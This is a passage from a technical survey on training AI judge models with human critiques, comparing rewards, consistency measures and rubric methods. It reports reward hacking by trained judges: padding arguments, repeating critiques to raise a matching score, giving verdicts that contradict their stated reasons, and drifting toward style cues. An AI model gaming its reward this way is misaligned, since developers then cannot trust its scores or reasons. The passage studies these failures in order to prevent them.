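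Narrow data can explain some of the losses. HelpSteer3 annotators skipped unsafe requests, which RewardBench 2 includes, and their short justifications are poor examples of how to work through a mathematics problem. Yet Gemma gained almost 9 points on RewardBench 2 from the same critiques, so narrow data can't be the whole explanation. The training settings may also matter, since the imitation judges had a learning rate 20 times that of the DPO judges, as in the experiment by Mahan and colleagues.

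Developers also use imitation to prepare a judge for reinforcement learning. RM-R1, as *ConsistRM* (2026) describes it, first learns to imitate high-quality reasoning and then trains on rewards for correct verdicts. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) divides its data between the two stages. Several strong models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, compare each pair of stories in both orders, and the judge imitates their critiques only for pairs on which all the verdicts agree. The other pairs, which are probably harder, are used for reinforcement learning, which rewards verdicts that match the human label.

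## Right verdicts for wrong reasons: measuring the critique

Three well-known families of judges from 2025 use outcome-only training, which rewards only the verdict. Depending on the prompt, RM-R1 either writes a rubric or solves the problem itself before comparing the responses. Its training starts with an imitation stage. Reward Reasoning Models skip that stage and start from models that already reason at length. DeepSeek-GRM writes principles and a critique, then scores each response, and is rewarded if the labelled winner has the highest score.

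All three receive 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so rewards of 1 and 0 would have the same effect.

### Why a flawed critique can earn full reward

Suppose a share $s$ of a judge's assessments rest on sound reasons and always reach the right verdict. The others reach it with probability $g$. Among the assessments that earn the reward, the share with unsound reasons is

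$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}.$$

Suppose 60% of assessments are sound and the rest are guesses between two responses. Then $g$, the chance that an unsound assessment reaches the right verdict, is 0.5, and a quarter of the rewarded assessments are unsound. If the judge picks the longer response instead of guessing, and longer responses win 70% of the time, $g$ is 0.7 and the share of rewarded assessments that are unsound rises to 32%. The share is much smaller for mathematics problems with numerical answers, where a flawed solution might be right 1% of the time. In that case, 0.7% of the rewarded solutions are unsound.

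Developers who train models on mathematics often remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions for this reason, or rewrite them so the model has to fill in the answer. Wang and colleagues, who developed RM-NLHF, point out that neither option is available for comparisons between two responses.

### Three measures of the mismatch

To find out how often judges are right for the wrong reasons, the RM-NLHF researchers compared judges' critiques with human ones on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the core arguments from each critique, leaving out minor complaints, and measured their overlap with an F1 score:

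$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the judge's arguments that match a human one and $R$ is the share of human arguments that the judge found. When the researchers use this score in training, a critique passes if it is above 0.5.

In the grapes example, the annotator argues that B is dangerously wrong and that A tells the owner to call a vet. Suppose a judge writes that B is wrong and that A lists the symptoms. One of its two arguments matches one of the annotator's two, so its F1 is exactly 0.5 and it fails. If Gemini had left out the symptoms as a minor point, the F1 would be 0.67 and the judge would pass.

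Among correct verdicts, the critique failed to match a person's in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid solutions were very rare. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers checked the mathematical solutions for validity but checked the critiques for agreement with a person's, so a sound critique that makes a different point counts as a failure.

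Lucky guesses could explain some of the mismatch. If every wrong verdict is an unlucky guess, lucky ones make up about $(1-a)/a$ of the correct verdicts at accuracy $a$. Using the HelpSteer3 accuracies from the same paper gives:

| Judge | Accuracy | Mismatch expected from guessing | Measured mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 21.8% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 24.3% | 33.6% |
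| RM-R1 7B | 65.0% | 53.9% | 44.2% |

The two larger models have more mismatches than guessing would produce, perhaps because they use cues that are right more than half the time or give valid reasons that the annotators didn't. RM-R1 has fewer than that, so some of its errors probably come from misleading cues rather than guesses.

Rationale Consistency, from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, gives partial credit instead of a pass or fail. Wang and colleagues ask a judge for a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and compare them with the atomic reasons in HelpSteer3-Atomic. An evaluator model gives each possible match between human reason $i$ and judge's reason $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1. Each reason can be used only once, so a single broad complaint can't match several human reasons. The measure is the average share of human reasons recovered under the best such matching:

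$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|R_h^{(k)}|}\; \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}^{(k)},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $R_h^{(k)}$ is the set of human reasons for pair $k$, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching.

On the request for "Tips" advertisements, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose Response B, as the annotators had. o3's critique included three of the four human reasons, for a score of 75%: some of A's ads were too long, A never named the product, and B, despite being the better response, left out the idea of playing in advance. o3-mini's critique favored B for its emoji, clear labels and heading "Under 100 Characters", and scored 0%. The heading concerns the right requirement, but o3-mini relied on it without counting the characters.

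Across all of HelpSteer3-Atomic, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

Wang and colleagues call this mismatch "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model whose goal differs from the one its developers intended and that behaves well during training so that they won't change it. A judge can pick the right response because of its emoji without having a hidden goal or strategy, so the results are not evidence of deceptive alignment in the usual sense.

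In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure what they call Spurious Correctness by comparing each critique with a reference judgement written by Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, Gemini is told to merge the annotators' comments into one judgement and treat their findings as true. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference (a collection of human preferences) have no annotator comments, so Gemini writes a critique conditioned on the label.

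Gemini 3 Pro then picks out the decisive reasons in the reference and checks whether the judge's critique names them. If $v_i$ is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, the measure is

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{l}_i = l_i \text{ and } v_i = 0\}}{\#\{i : \hat{l}_i = l_i\}},$$

where $\hat{l}_i$ is the judge's verdict and $l_i$ the label. In one of their examples, a user is upset about freezing during a presentation. The judge picks the sympathetic response because it has a bulleted list, while the reference prefers it for its empathy, so the correct verdict counts as spurious.

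On HelpSteer3, the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model and an untrained Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy, 74.7% and 74.1%, but the Reward Reasoning Model's rate of Spurious Correctness was 59.0%, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

The three measures differ in what they count:

| | RM-NLHF's mismatch rate | Rationale Consistency | Spurious Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | human critiques | human atomic reasons | a reference written by Gemini 3 Pro |
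| Result for each critique | pass or fail | share of reasons recovered | pass or fail |
| Includes wrong verdicts | no | yes | no |
| Extra reasons | lower the score | use up limited places | make no difference |
| Better result | lower | higher | lower |

### What outcome-only training does to critiques

Wang and colleagues measured a judge's Rationale Consistency before and after outcome-only training. It fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108 on HelpSteer3-Atomic, a relative drop of about 16%, and from 0.2385 to 0.1677 on their creative-writing set, a relative drop of about 30%. Accuracy on the training data did not reveal the decline, since it rose just as much for this judge as for a second one that they also rewarded for its reasons.

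They also sorted the judge's reasons by type. Before training, 93.6% cited specific evidence from the responses. Afterwards only 45.4% did. Another 32.7% named a standard without saying where a response fell short, such as "the code has a logical error", and 21.8% were generic remarks like "Response B is more detailed". In the preprint, Wang and colleagues describe using DeepSeek-R1 to tag individual flaws, three of which became much more common:

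| Flaw | Before training | After outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Praises one response without comparing it with the other | 17.76% | 61.97% |
| Concerns only style, such as format, length or tone | 3.81% | 26.24% |
| Can't be confirmed or refuted from the responses | 2.31% | 21.17% |

One-sided praise can be a good reason. "A tells the owner to call a vet" is specific and true, but it would count as a flaw here. The increase in reasons about style is more worrying, because critiques should help a judge ignore style.

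Wang and colleagues think this happens because checking evidence takes effort and adds little to the reward. If counting the characters in four advertisements and relying on the heading both lead to verdict B, GRPO reinforces them equally, and the judge can drift towards relying on the heading, which takes less effort.

But the written reasons may have deteriorated more than the judging did. The judge reasons before it writes its list, and may have already reached a verdict by then. It could count the characters while reasoning and then write only that B "follows the instructions better". Outcome-only training never rewards the list, so nothing keeps it informative. Researchers could separate the two explanations by applying the same measures to the reasoning before the list.

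Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in one of two judges. They trained both on the same data using PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. These are the rates of Spurious Correctness before and after:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% → 44.6% | 24.6% → 25.9% | 45.2% → 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% → 46.9% | 20.1% → 29.0% | 36.9% → 45.7% |

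The 14B judge got worse by 7 to 9 points on every test, although its accuracy rose slightly. The 8B judge barely changed on the same measure, but its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, and the share of all pairs on which both verdict and critique were right rose from 62.4% to 66.1%. Outcome-only training can therefore improve a judge's reasons even while the proportion of spurious verdicts rises a little.

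The RM-NLHF paper has weaker evidence of a decline. Wang and colleagues counted the different adjectives and verbs in critiques of the held-out pairs. A judge trained only on outcomes used 1,633, while one also rewarded for matching human critiques used 4,436. The first judge used words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" more, and the second used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more. The comparison doesn't include the judge before training, so it can't show that the first judge's vocabulary shrank. A judge that wrote longer critiques would also have a higher count.

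### How far to trust the measures

RM-NLHF tested its measure on 49 HelpSteer3 examples in which people had marked the judge's critique as correct or not. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for core arguments agreed with the human mark on 45 of them, or 91.84%. When Gemini assessed the critique directly, without a human critique to compare it with, it agreed on only 36. The human critique clearly helps, but with so few examples the 95% interval for the 91.84% runs from about 81% to 97%. RM-NLHF also compared seven scoring methods with each of three models on the same 49 examples, so the results for the best combinations are probably somewhat too high.

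For Spurious Correctness, people checked 53 HelpSteer3 critiques by Qwen3-14B, all with correct verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions had an F1 score of 0.9044 against theirs. But accepting every critique would score 0.75 if about 60% were acceptable, as the measure suggests for Qwen3-14B. The human checkers also judged only whether each critique agreed with Gemini's reference, so the test can't show whether the reference gave the right reasons.

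This matters because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, checked the critiques and was also one of the judges under test. It had the lowest rate of Spurious Correctness on all three datasets:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 12.5% | 8.7% |

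On HelpSteer3, the annotators' comments limit what Gemini 3 Pro can put in the reference, whereas on PPE-Preference it chooses the reasons itself. Its rate is 71% lower on PPE-Preference, while the rates of the other three are 30% to 41% lower. One would expect this if Gemini tends to agree with its own reasons, though the datasets also differ in other ways. The comparison of judges before and after training is less exposed to this problem because the same checker and references apply to both.

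Rationale Consistency doesn't depend much on which model does the matching. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-R1, the scores of the tested judges were almost the same, with an $R^2$ of 0.983. The two evaluators agree on average, but they could share mistakes that a person would notice. The human reasons also lean towards criticism, because the instructions for splitting the critiques limited GPT-5 to problems and errors. A judge that turns from criticism to praise may lose matches even when its praise is accurate.

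The rates depend heavily on the method. On HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a mismatch rate of 26.10% by RM-NLHF's measure and a Spurious Correctness of 12.4%. The rates differ probably partly because RM-NLHF's F1 score penalises extra arguments, while Lai and colleagues check only for the decisive ones. A checker's bias towards its own critiques is an unlikely cause, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got the higher rate when it checked its own. Rates from different papers shouldn't be compared, but both measures got worse after outcome-only training, which suggests that the decline isn't specific to one method.

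All three measures can also reject a valid reason because no annotator gave it. One HelpSteer3 user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and one response takes this to be Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers. GPT-5 objected that the user probably meant Douglas Hurd, another of her ministers, and got no credit. An annotator had in fact mentioned that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the model that split the critiques dropped the remark as irrelevant. The omission did little harm here because GPT-5 also found all three reasons on the list, but a judge that had given only the point about Hurd would have scored zero.

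Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning can justify the same preference, but consider this a minor problem in practice because the strongest models rarely fail their test. The low failure rates for GPT-5 and Claude give this view some support, since neither model wrote the references. But strong language models may have reasons in common that people don't share.

Comparing annotators with each other would better show how much disagreement is normal. HelpSteer3 has three judgements for each pair, so researchers could list the reasons two annotators gave and measure what share of those reasons the third also gave. If that share is about 40%, as it is for the best models, then those models already agree with annotators as much as annotators agree with one another. If it is 80%, the models recover only about half as many reasons as a person does.

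## Rewarding a judge for agreeing with human critiques

When a judge reaches the right verdict on every attempt at a pair, outcome-only training gives each attempt the same reward, so the judge learns nothing from the pair. If the pair comes with a human critique, developers can also reward the judge for giving the same reasons as the person who wrote it.

Suppose a judge writes four critiques of the grapes pair and chooses A each time. The annotator's two reasons were the danger of poisoning and A's advice to call a vet. Each critique earns 1 for its verdict, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the F1 score between its reasons and the annotator's is above 0.5.

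| Critique | F1 | Advantage, outcome only | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grapes can poison dogs, so B is wrong. A says to call a vet." | 1.00 | 0 | 1.5 | +1 |
| "Grapes can poison dogs, so B is wrong." | 0.67 | 0 | 1.5 | +1 |
| "A has bullet points. A is polite. Grapes can poison dogs, so B is wrong." | 0.40 | 0 | 1.0 | −1 |
| "A has bullet points. A is longer." | 0.00 | 0 | 1.0 | −1 |

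With the bonus, the mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, and training raises the probability of the two critiques that focus on the annotator's reasons.

The size of the bonus makes no difference here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A bonus of 0.01 would also give advantages of +1 and −1. Li and colleagues subtract the group's mean without dividing, so in their version a small bonus has a small effect.

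### Three rewards

RM-NLHF uses this kind of bonus. If $\hat{l}$ is the judge's verdict and $l$ the label, Wang and colleagues set the reward to

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has an invalid format} \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{l} \neq l \\ 1 + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[F_1 > 0.5] & \text{if } \hat{l} = l, \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and $F_1$ compares the core arguments of the judge's critique with those of the human one. A wrong verdict earns no bonus, since critiques that lead to wrong verdicts almost never match the human ones anyway. During training, GPT-5 mini does the comparing, at less than a seventh of Gemini 2.5 Pro's price per token. On the 49 examples that people had marked, it agreed with them 42 times, compared with 45 for Gemini.

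In Rationale Consistency training, the judge lists its reasons from most to least important before giving its verdict. Wang and colleagues at the Qwen team have a language model match the list one-to-one with the atomic human reasons, then calculate the average precision:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|R_h|} \sum_{k} P@k \cdot m_k, \qquad R = \text{AP} \times \mathbf{1}[\hat{l} = l].$$

Here $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's reason at rank $k$ has a match and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that have a match.

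The request for "Tips" advertisements had four human reasons. If a judge lists five reasons and those at ranks 1, 3 and 4 have matches, its average precision is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{4}\right) \approx 0.604.$$

If the matches are instead at ranks 3, 4 and 5, it is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{4} + \frac{3}{5}\right) \approx 0.358.$$

Both lists recover three of the four human reasons and have an F1 of 0.67. The difference comes entirely from the order, so the judge has an incentive to put the human reasons first.

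R-Align has the simplest reward. Lai and colleagues have a checker decide whether the judge's critique names the decisive reasons in a reference, and record the result as $v$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l \text{ and } v = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They train with PPO instead of GRPO. Gemini 3 Pro does the checking in their benchmark but would be too expensive for training, so they use GPT-OSS-120B there instead. Its decisions agree with Gemini's at an F1 of 83.5% on HelpSteer3 and 90.7% on RewardBench 2.

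For the four grapes critiques, the rewards are as follows, assuming that R-Align's checker treats the poisoning as the only decisive reason:

| Reasons in the critique | RM-NLHF, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Rationale Consistency | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, vet | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Poisoning | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Bullet points, politeness, poisoning | 1.0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Bullet points, length | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0 |

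RM-NLHF still gives the critique about bullet points and length a reward of 1 for picking the right response. The other two methods give it 0, the same as for a wrong verdict. This discourages bad reasons more strongly, but it also withholds reward from good reasons that an incomplete reference leaves out. If none of the judge's critiques match the reference, all the rewards are zero and training gives the judge no signal about which response is better.

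RM-NLHF can also discourage right verdicts whose reasons don't match the human critique, depending on $\lambda$. Suppose six of eight assessments reach the right verdict and three of those six match the critique. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mean reward is 0.94, so a right verdict without a match scores slightly above average and becomes more likely. With $\lambda = 1$, the mean is 1.125, so the same assessment scores below average and becomes less likely.

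None of the three rewards helps when all the verdicts are wrong, because every assessment then gets a reward of zero. Li and colleagues point out that this discards information, since the critiques may have failed in different ways.

### What the controlled comparisons found

The Qwen team trained two judges on HelpSteer3 with and without the reward for reasons, keeping the training otherwise identical. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

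| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

Both judges improved on both tests, which are out-of-distribution for a judge trained on HelpSteer3. Most of the gain was on JudgeBench, where the 14B judge got 32 more of the 350 pairs right and the 30B judge got 22 more. The 14B judge's gain there is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 30B judge's is close to the smallest gain that can be distinguished from chance with 350 pairs.

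Wang and colleagues emphasize the results on code, and suggest that the reward for reasons taught the judges to verify code. On RM-Bench, accuracy on code rose by 4.4 points for the 14B judge and 3.1 for the 30B judge. JudgeBench is weaker evidence because it has only 42 coding pairs. The 30B judge got eight more of them right, but the 14B judge got only two more.

Some of the improvement may come from the finer-grained reward rather than the human content of the reasons. Average precision takes many values, so it separates critiques that a reward of 1 or 0 would treat as equal, and the judge can learn from more of the training pairs. A judge rewarded for matching reasons a language model wrote freely would have the same advantage, so comparing the two judges would show how much the human reasons contribute.

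R-Align mostly changed the judge's reasons and left its accuracy about the same. The table compares it with outcome-only training on the same data:

| Judge | Test | Accuracy, outcome-only → R-Align | Spurious Correctness, outcome-only → R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 73.1 | 44.6 → 34.6 |
| | RewardBench 2 | 89.2 → 89.8 | 25.9 → 21.7 |
| | PPE-Preference | 63.7 → 63.6 | 47.4 → 34.9 |
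| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 46.9 → 29.2 |
| | RewardBench 2 | 88.1 → 92.0 | 29.0 → 14.6 |
| | PPE-Preference | 65.7 → 65.7 | 45.7 → 26.9 |

On HelpSteer3, R-Align brought the 14B judge's Spurious Correctness well below the 40.0% it had before any training, so it improved the judge as well as preventing the decline that outcome-only training causes. The share of pairs on which both the judge's verdict and its reasons were right rose from 40.1% to 54.0%.

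Accuracy may have changed so little because HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference are hard to improve on. Even the best large commercial models in the same comparison scored only about 80% on HelpSteer3 and 70% on PPE-Preference. The only clear gain in accuracy, 3.9 points for the 14B judge, was on RewardBench 2, where the labels depend less on taste.

An outside test of the released 8B judge was less favourable. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that it scored 72.8% on RM-Bench and 48.6% on JudgeBench, where they counted a pair as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders. A judge they trained from the same Qwen3-8B model, using only verdicts, scored 73.5% and 48.3%. The two judges had different training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of R-Align's reward, but it gives no sign that better reasons made the 8B judge more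 accurate on new kinds of data.

The evidence for the direct form of RM-NLHF's reward, which uses a human critique for every pair, comes from training two small models based on DeepSeek-R1 for one pass over HelpSteer3. After about 70 of 150 steps, both models did better on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs than versions rewarded only for outcomes, and they stayed ahead for the rest of training.

Wang and colleagues also removed the process reward from their full 7B system, which uses a second model to estimate the bonus for pairs without human critiques. They report averages of 64.8% with the process reward and 61.6% without it, a difference of 3.2 points. But the 64.8% average covers only six of the seven tests and omits one of the two lowest scores. Over all seven, the full system averages 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points.

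### What it costs to compare critiques

Training on HelpSteer3's 36,255 pairs with eight critiques each takes about 290,000 comparisons per pass. In RM-NLHF, the scoring can run while the judge is still writing other critiques, which avoids most of the delay. Each training step took 196 seconds instead of 156 for the full 7B system, and 766 instead of 655 for the 32B system.

Much of that extra time goes to the second model. Judging by the breakdown of each step, the direct form would take about 176 seconds at 7B and 660 at 32B, increases of 13% and 1%. Developers also pay for the external model that makes the comparisons. The method adds no time or expense at test time, because the finished judge works without a reference critique.

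### How judges game the reward

A judge can learn to score higher on agreement with human critiques without judging better. Wang and colleagues first tried rewarding recall, the share of the human arguments that the judge's critique covers. The judge learned to write too many arguments, and its accuracy on benchmarks fell while its training reward rose.

Recall over all the arguments had looked like the best measure on the 49 marked examples, where it agreed with people 46 times when Gemini did the comparison. But the judges that wrote those critiques had no incentive to pad them. A measure can therefore be accurate on ordinary critiques and still be a poor training target.

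F1 penalises padding. If a judge gives 20 reasons for preferring A and they include both of the annotator's, its recall is 1 but its F1 is only 0.18. In long training runs, however, the judge began repeating the same critique over and over. Its responses became very long, and its process reward rose while its accuracy fell.

Repeating a matching argument can work because it raises precision if the scorer counts each copy separately. If the judge writes that B is wrong and that A lists symptoms, its critique has an F1 of 0.5, which just misses the threshold. If it states twice that B is wrong, two of its three arguments match, and the F1 rises to 0.57. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

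Rationale Consistency training is less vulnerable to repetition, because each human reason can match only one of the judge's. But average precision doesn't penalise reasons that come after the last match, so a judge loses nothing by adding more at the end. In the advertising example, a fourth match at rank 20 would raise the score from 0.604 to 0.654, which is a small gain. Wang and colleagues don't limit the number of reasons during training, but they limit every judge to the same number when they measure consistency, so padding can't explain their results.

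When rewarded for its reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. It could explain that grapes poison dogs, choose B, and still earn the full reward, because its choice no longer affected it. Multiplying the score for the reasons by the verdict's correctness removes the reward for such contradictions.

RM-NLHF's requirement that the verdict be right has a smaller measured effect. When Wang and colleagues also gave the bonus to wrong verdicts, the average over the seven tests fell by only 0.6 points, and accuracy rose slightly on two of them. Their training curves are stronger evidence for the requirement, because without it the match with human critiques stopped improving late in training and sometimes got worse.

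### What agreement leaves out

Rationale Consistency training improved the judge's agreement with people much more on familiar data. Consistency rose from 25.1% to 37.2% on HelpSteer3-Atomic, but only from 23.9% to 25.3% on the creative-writing set, which has different annotators. That set has only 207 examples, so the 1.4-point gain could be due to chance. Outcome-only training lowered consistency on this set, so the new reward's main benefit there was to prevent a decline.

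The judge probably did not improve on HelpSteer3-Atomic by exploiting how one model matches reasons, because a Qwen model did the matching in training and DeepSeek-R1 did it in the test. The share of the judge's reasons that cite specific evidence rose to 98.7%, and one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. The judge may partly be imitating a format, since the atomic human reasons lean towards criticism and a judge could get little reward for praise.

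A critique can also match a human reason and still be unsound. A judge might write that B is wrong because grapes contain theobromine, the substance that makes chocolate dangerous to dogs. This would probably match the annotator's point about poisoning, but grapes don't contain theobromine. Sun and colleagues make this objection to all three methods, and add that a critique can be valid without resembling the reference.

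Their alternative, DeCert, scores a critique without a reference critique. It takes the geometric mean of three scores:

- *Soundness* is high if the evidence supports each claim and the conclusions follow from the claims. A conclusion can score no higher than its weakest premise.
- *Coverage* is the share of the important issues that the critique addresses, weighted by importance. A language model lists these issues without seeing the critique.
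- *Decision support* is high if the verified claims favour the verdict even under the least favourable assumptions about whatever the critique leaves open.

For each pair, Sun and colleagues collect eight judgements, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If all eight verdicts are right and the gap between the best and worst critiques is large enough, they use DPO to train the judge to prefer the best critique to the worst. About 3,000 of their 8,000 training pairs are of this kind. The rest contrast a right verdict with a wrong one.

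The Qwen3-8B judge scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, up from 73.5% when trained on verdicts alone, and 52.0% on JudgeBench, up from 48.3%. A Llama judge gained 3.7 and 3.5 points. This suggests that part of the benefit of rewarding reasons doesn't depend on human critiques. But DeCert still compares each critique with a list of issues, and a language model writing that list would leave off the most important issue if it didn't know that grapes are poisonous.

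R-Align also relies on a model for its references. As in the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro merges the human comments on HelpSteer3 pairs and writes critiques conditioned on the preference label for all other pairs. Here, those other pairs come from general, coding and mathematics preference collections. If Gemini finds no important difference between the responses, it is instructed to explain the label by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting. On such pairs, R-Align can require the judge to cite a spurious cue.

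A wrong label also does more damage here than in outcome-only training, because the judge then gets its reward only if it chooses the worse response and defends it the same way Gemini does.

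## Turning critiques into rubrics and checklists

The critique of the grapes pair covers two existing responses, but a policy in training keeps writing new ones, which nobody critiques. Developers can reuse the critique by turning it into a rubric and having a language model check any answer against it. If every item is a yes-or-no question, researchers call the rubric a checklist.

### From a critique to a score

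The annotator wrote, "B is dangerously wrong, since grapes can poison dogs. A gets this right and tells the owner to call a vet." The table shows how this critique becomes a rubric.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Extract the claims | B is wrong about grapes. A is right about grapes. A tells the owner to call a vet. |
| Remove what is specific to one response | Doesn't call grapes safe. Says that grapes can poison dogs. Tells the owner when to call a vet. |
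| Merge duplicates | Says that grapes can poison dogs. Tells the owner when to call a vet. |
| Choose the scope | Use these criteria only for this question. |
| Set the weights | 5 for the warning, 3 for the vet. |

Merging works here because the two claims about grapes concern the same quality. But the merged criterion no longer distinguishes an answer that never mentions whether grapes are safe from one that recommends them, since both fail.

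A common way to score a response, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also uses, is the normalised weighted sum

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Response A scores 1 and Response B scores 0. The same rubric can score responses the annotator never saw:

| New response | Warning (5) | Vet (3) | Score |
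|---|---|---|---|
| "Grapes can poison dogs, so call a vet if he has eaten any." | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| "No. Grapes can poison dogs." | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| "A few grapes are fine. Call a vet if he eats a whole bunch." | 0 | 1 | 0.375 |
| "I'm not sure, so don't give him any yet." | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |

The weights of 5 and 3 are a guess. Both criteria favour A in the original pair, so any positive weights would reproduce its label. With many labelled pairs, developers could estimate the weights from

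$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\big[s_k(x,A) - s_k(x,B)\big]\Big),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model with a visible list of qualities as its input. To learn how the criteria trade off, they would need pairs in which different criteria favour different responses.

The last step is to check whether the rubric reproduces preferences that weren't used to write it. Suppose developers widen the rubric to cover all questions about what pets can eat, and change the warning criterion to "Says that the food is dangerous". The rubric would still work for chocolate. But on a held-out pair about carrots, "Yes, carrots are a healthy treat" would score 0, and "No, carrots are poisonous. Call a vet if he has eaten any" would score 1. The developers could fix this by requiring the answer to be correct about whether the food is dangerous, and by applying the vet criterion only to dangerous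 foods.

The wider rubric applies to many more questions, but it no longer includes the fact that grapes are poisonous, so the model using it has to identify dangerous foods on its own.

### Metrics from human comments

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar procedure to comments on AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks such as browsing websites or playing games. People wrote one comment on each run, each in less than five minutes. The agent's users wrote the comments in one dataset, and five of the researchers wrote them in the others.

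GPT-4o splits each comment into aspects. Each aspect has a behaviour, what the person wrote about it, and whether the remark was positive or negative. One user liked an agent's holiday itinerary but complained that the agent froze at the end, which makes two aspects. Another model then groups similar aspects into metrics. It can put the complaint about freezing together with praise for an agent that quickly ran a script, because both concern responsiveness. Zhu and colleagues first tried ordinary statistical clustering, but it mostly grouped comments by task.

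Each metric has a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. A judge rates a new run on each metric as good, bad or not applicable. Zhu and colleagues then compare the ratings with the human comments in two ways:

- *Coverage* is the share of aspects in the comments that match one of the judge's ratings.
- *Redundancy* is the share of the judge's good and bad ratings that match nothing in the comments.

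They generate sets of metrics of different sizes and, among those within one percentage point of the best coverage, choose the least redundant. Coverage levels off at six to ten metrics. It reached 88% on two web-browsing datasets but only 60% on Sotopia, which simulates social situations. Coverage was less than 5% lower on held-out comments, so the metrics also cover comments that weren't used to create them.

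Low redundancy is a questionable goal. The average comment mentions only one or two aspects, so a metric counts as redundant even when it correctly identifies a problem the commenter left out.

To test the metrics, Zhu and colleagues used them to choose training examples for a web-browsing agent. Its success rate rose from 34.8% to 39.7% over three rounds, while choosing examples by whether the agent reached its goal brought no significant improvement. They also used the metrics to guide rewrites of an agent's instructions for the puzzle game Baba Is AI. That agent's success rate rose from 33.3% to 52.7% according to the paper's table, or from 25% to 55% according to its text. They did not rewrite the instructions without the metrics for comparison, so part of this gain may come from three rounds of careful rewriting.

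EnGRICH also learns rubrics from human critiques, but Li and colleagues use them to grade a judge's critiques instead of the responses.

### Rubrics without human text

Most rubric systems don't use human comments. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds a large collection of rubrics by showing a language model two responses and the preference label, then asking for criteria that explain the difference. The criteria include "hard rules", which are explicit requirements in the prompt, and "principles", which are more general qualities such as sound reasoning. The model then uses the rubric to judge the pair, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict doesn't match the preference label.

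This filter tests each rubric on the same pair it was written to explain. As with label-conditioned critiques, the model could justify a mistaken label, and the rubric would still pass. The researchers train one 8-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics that pass, given only the prompt, and a second to judge pairs with them. They call the combined system Rubric-RM.

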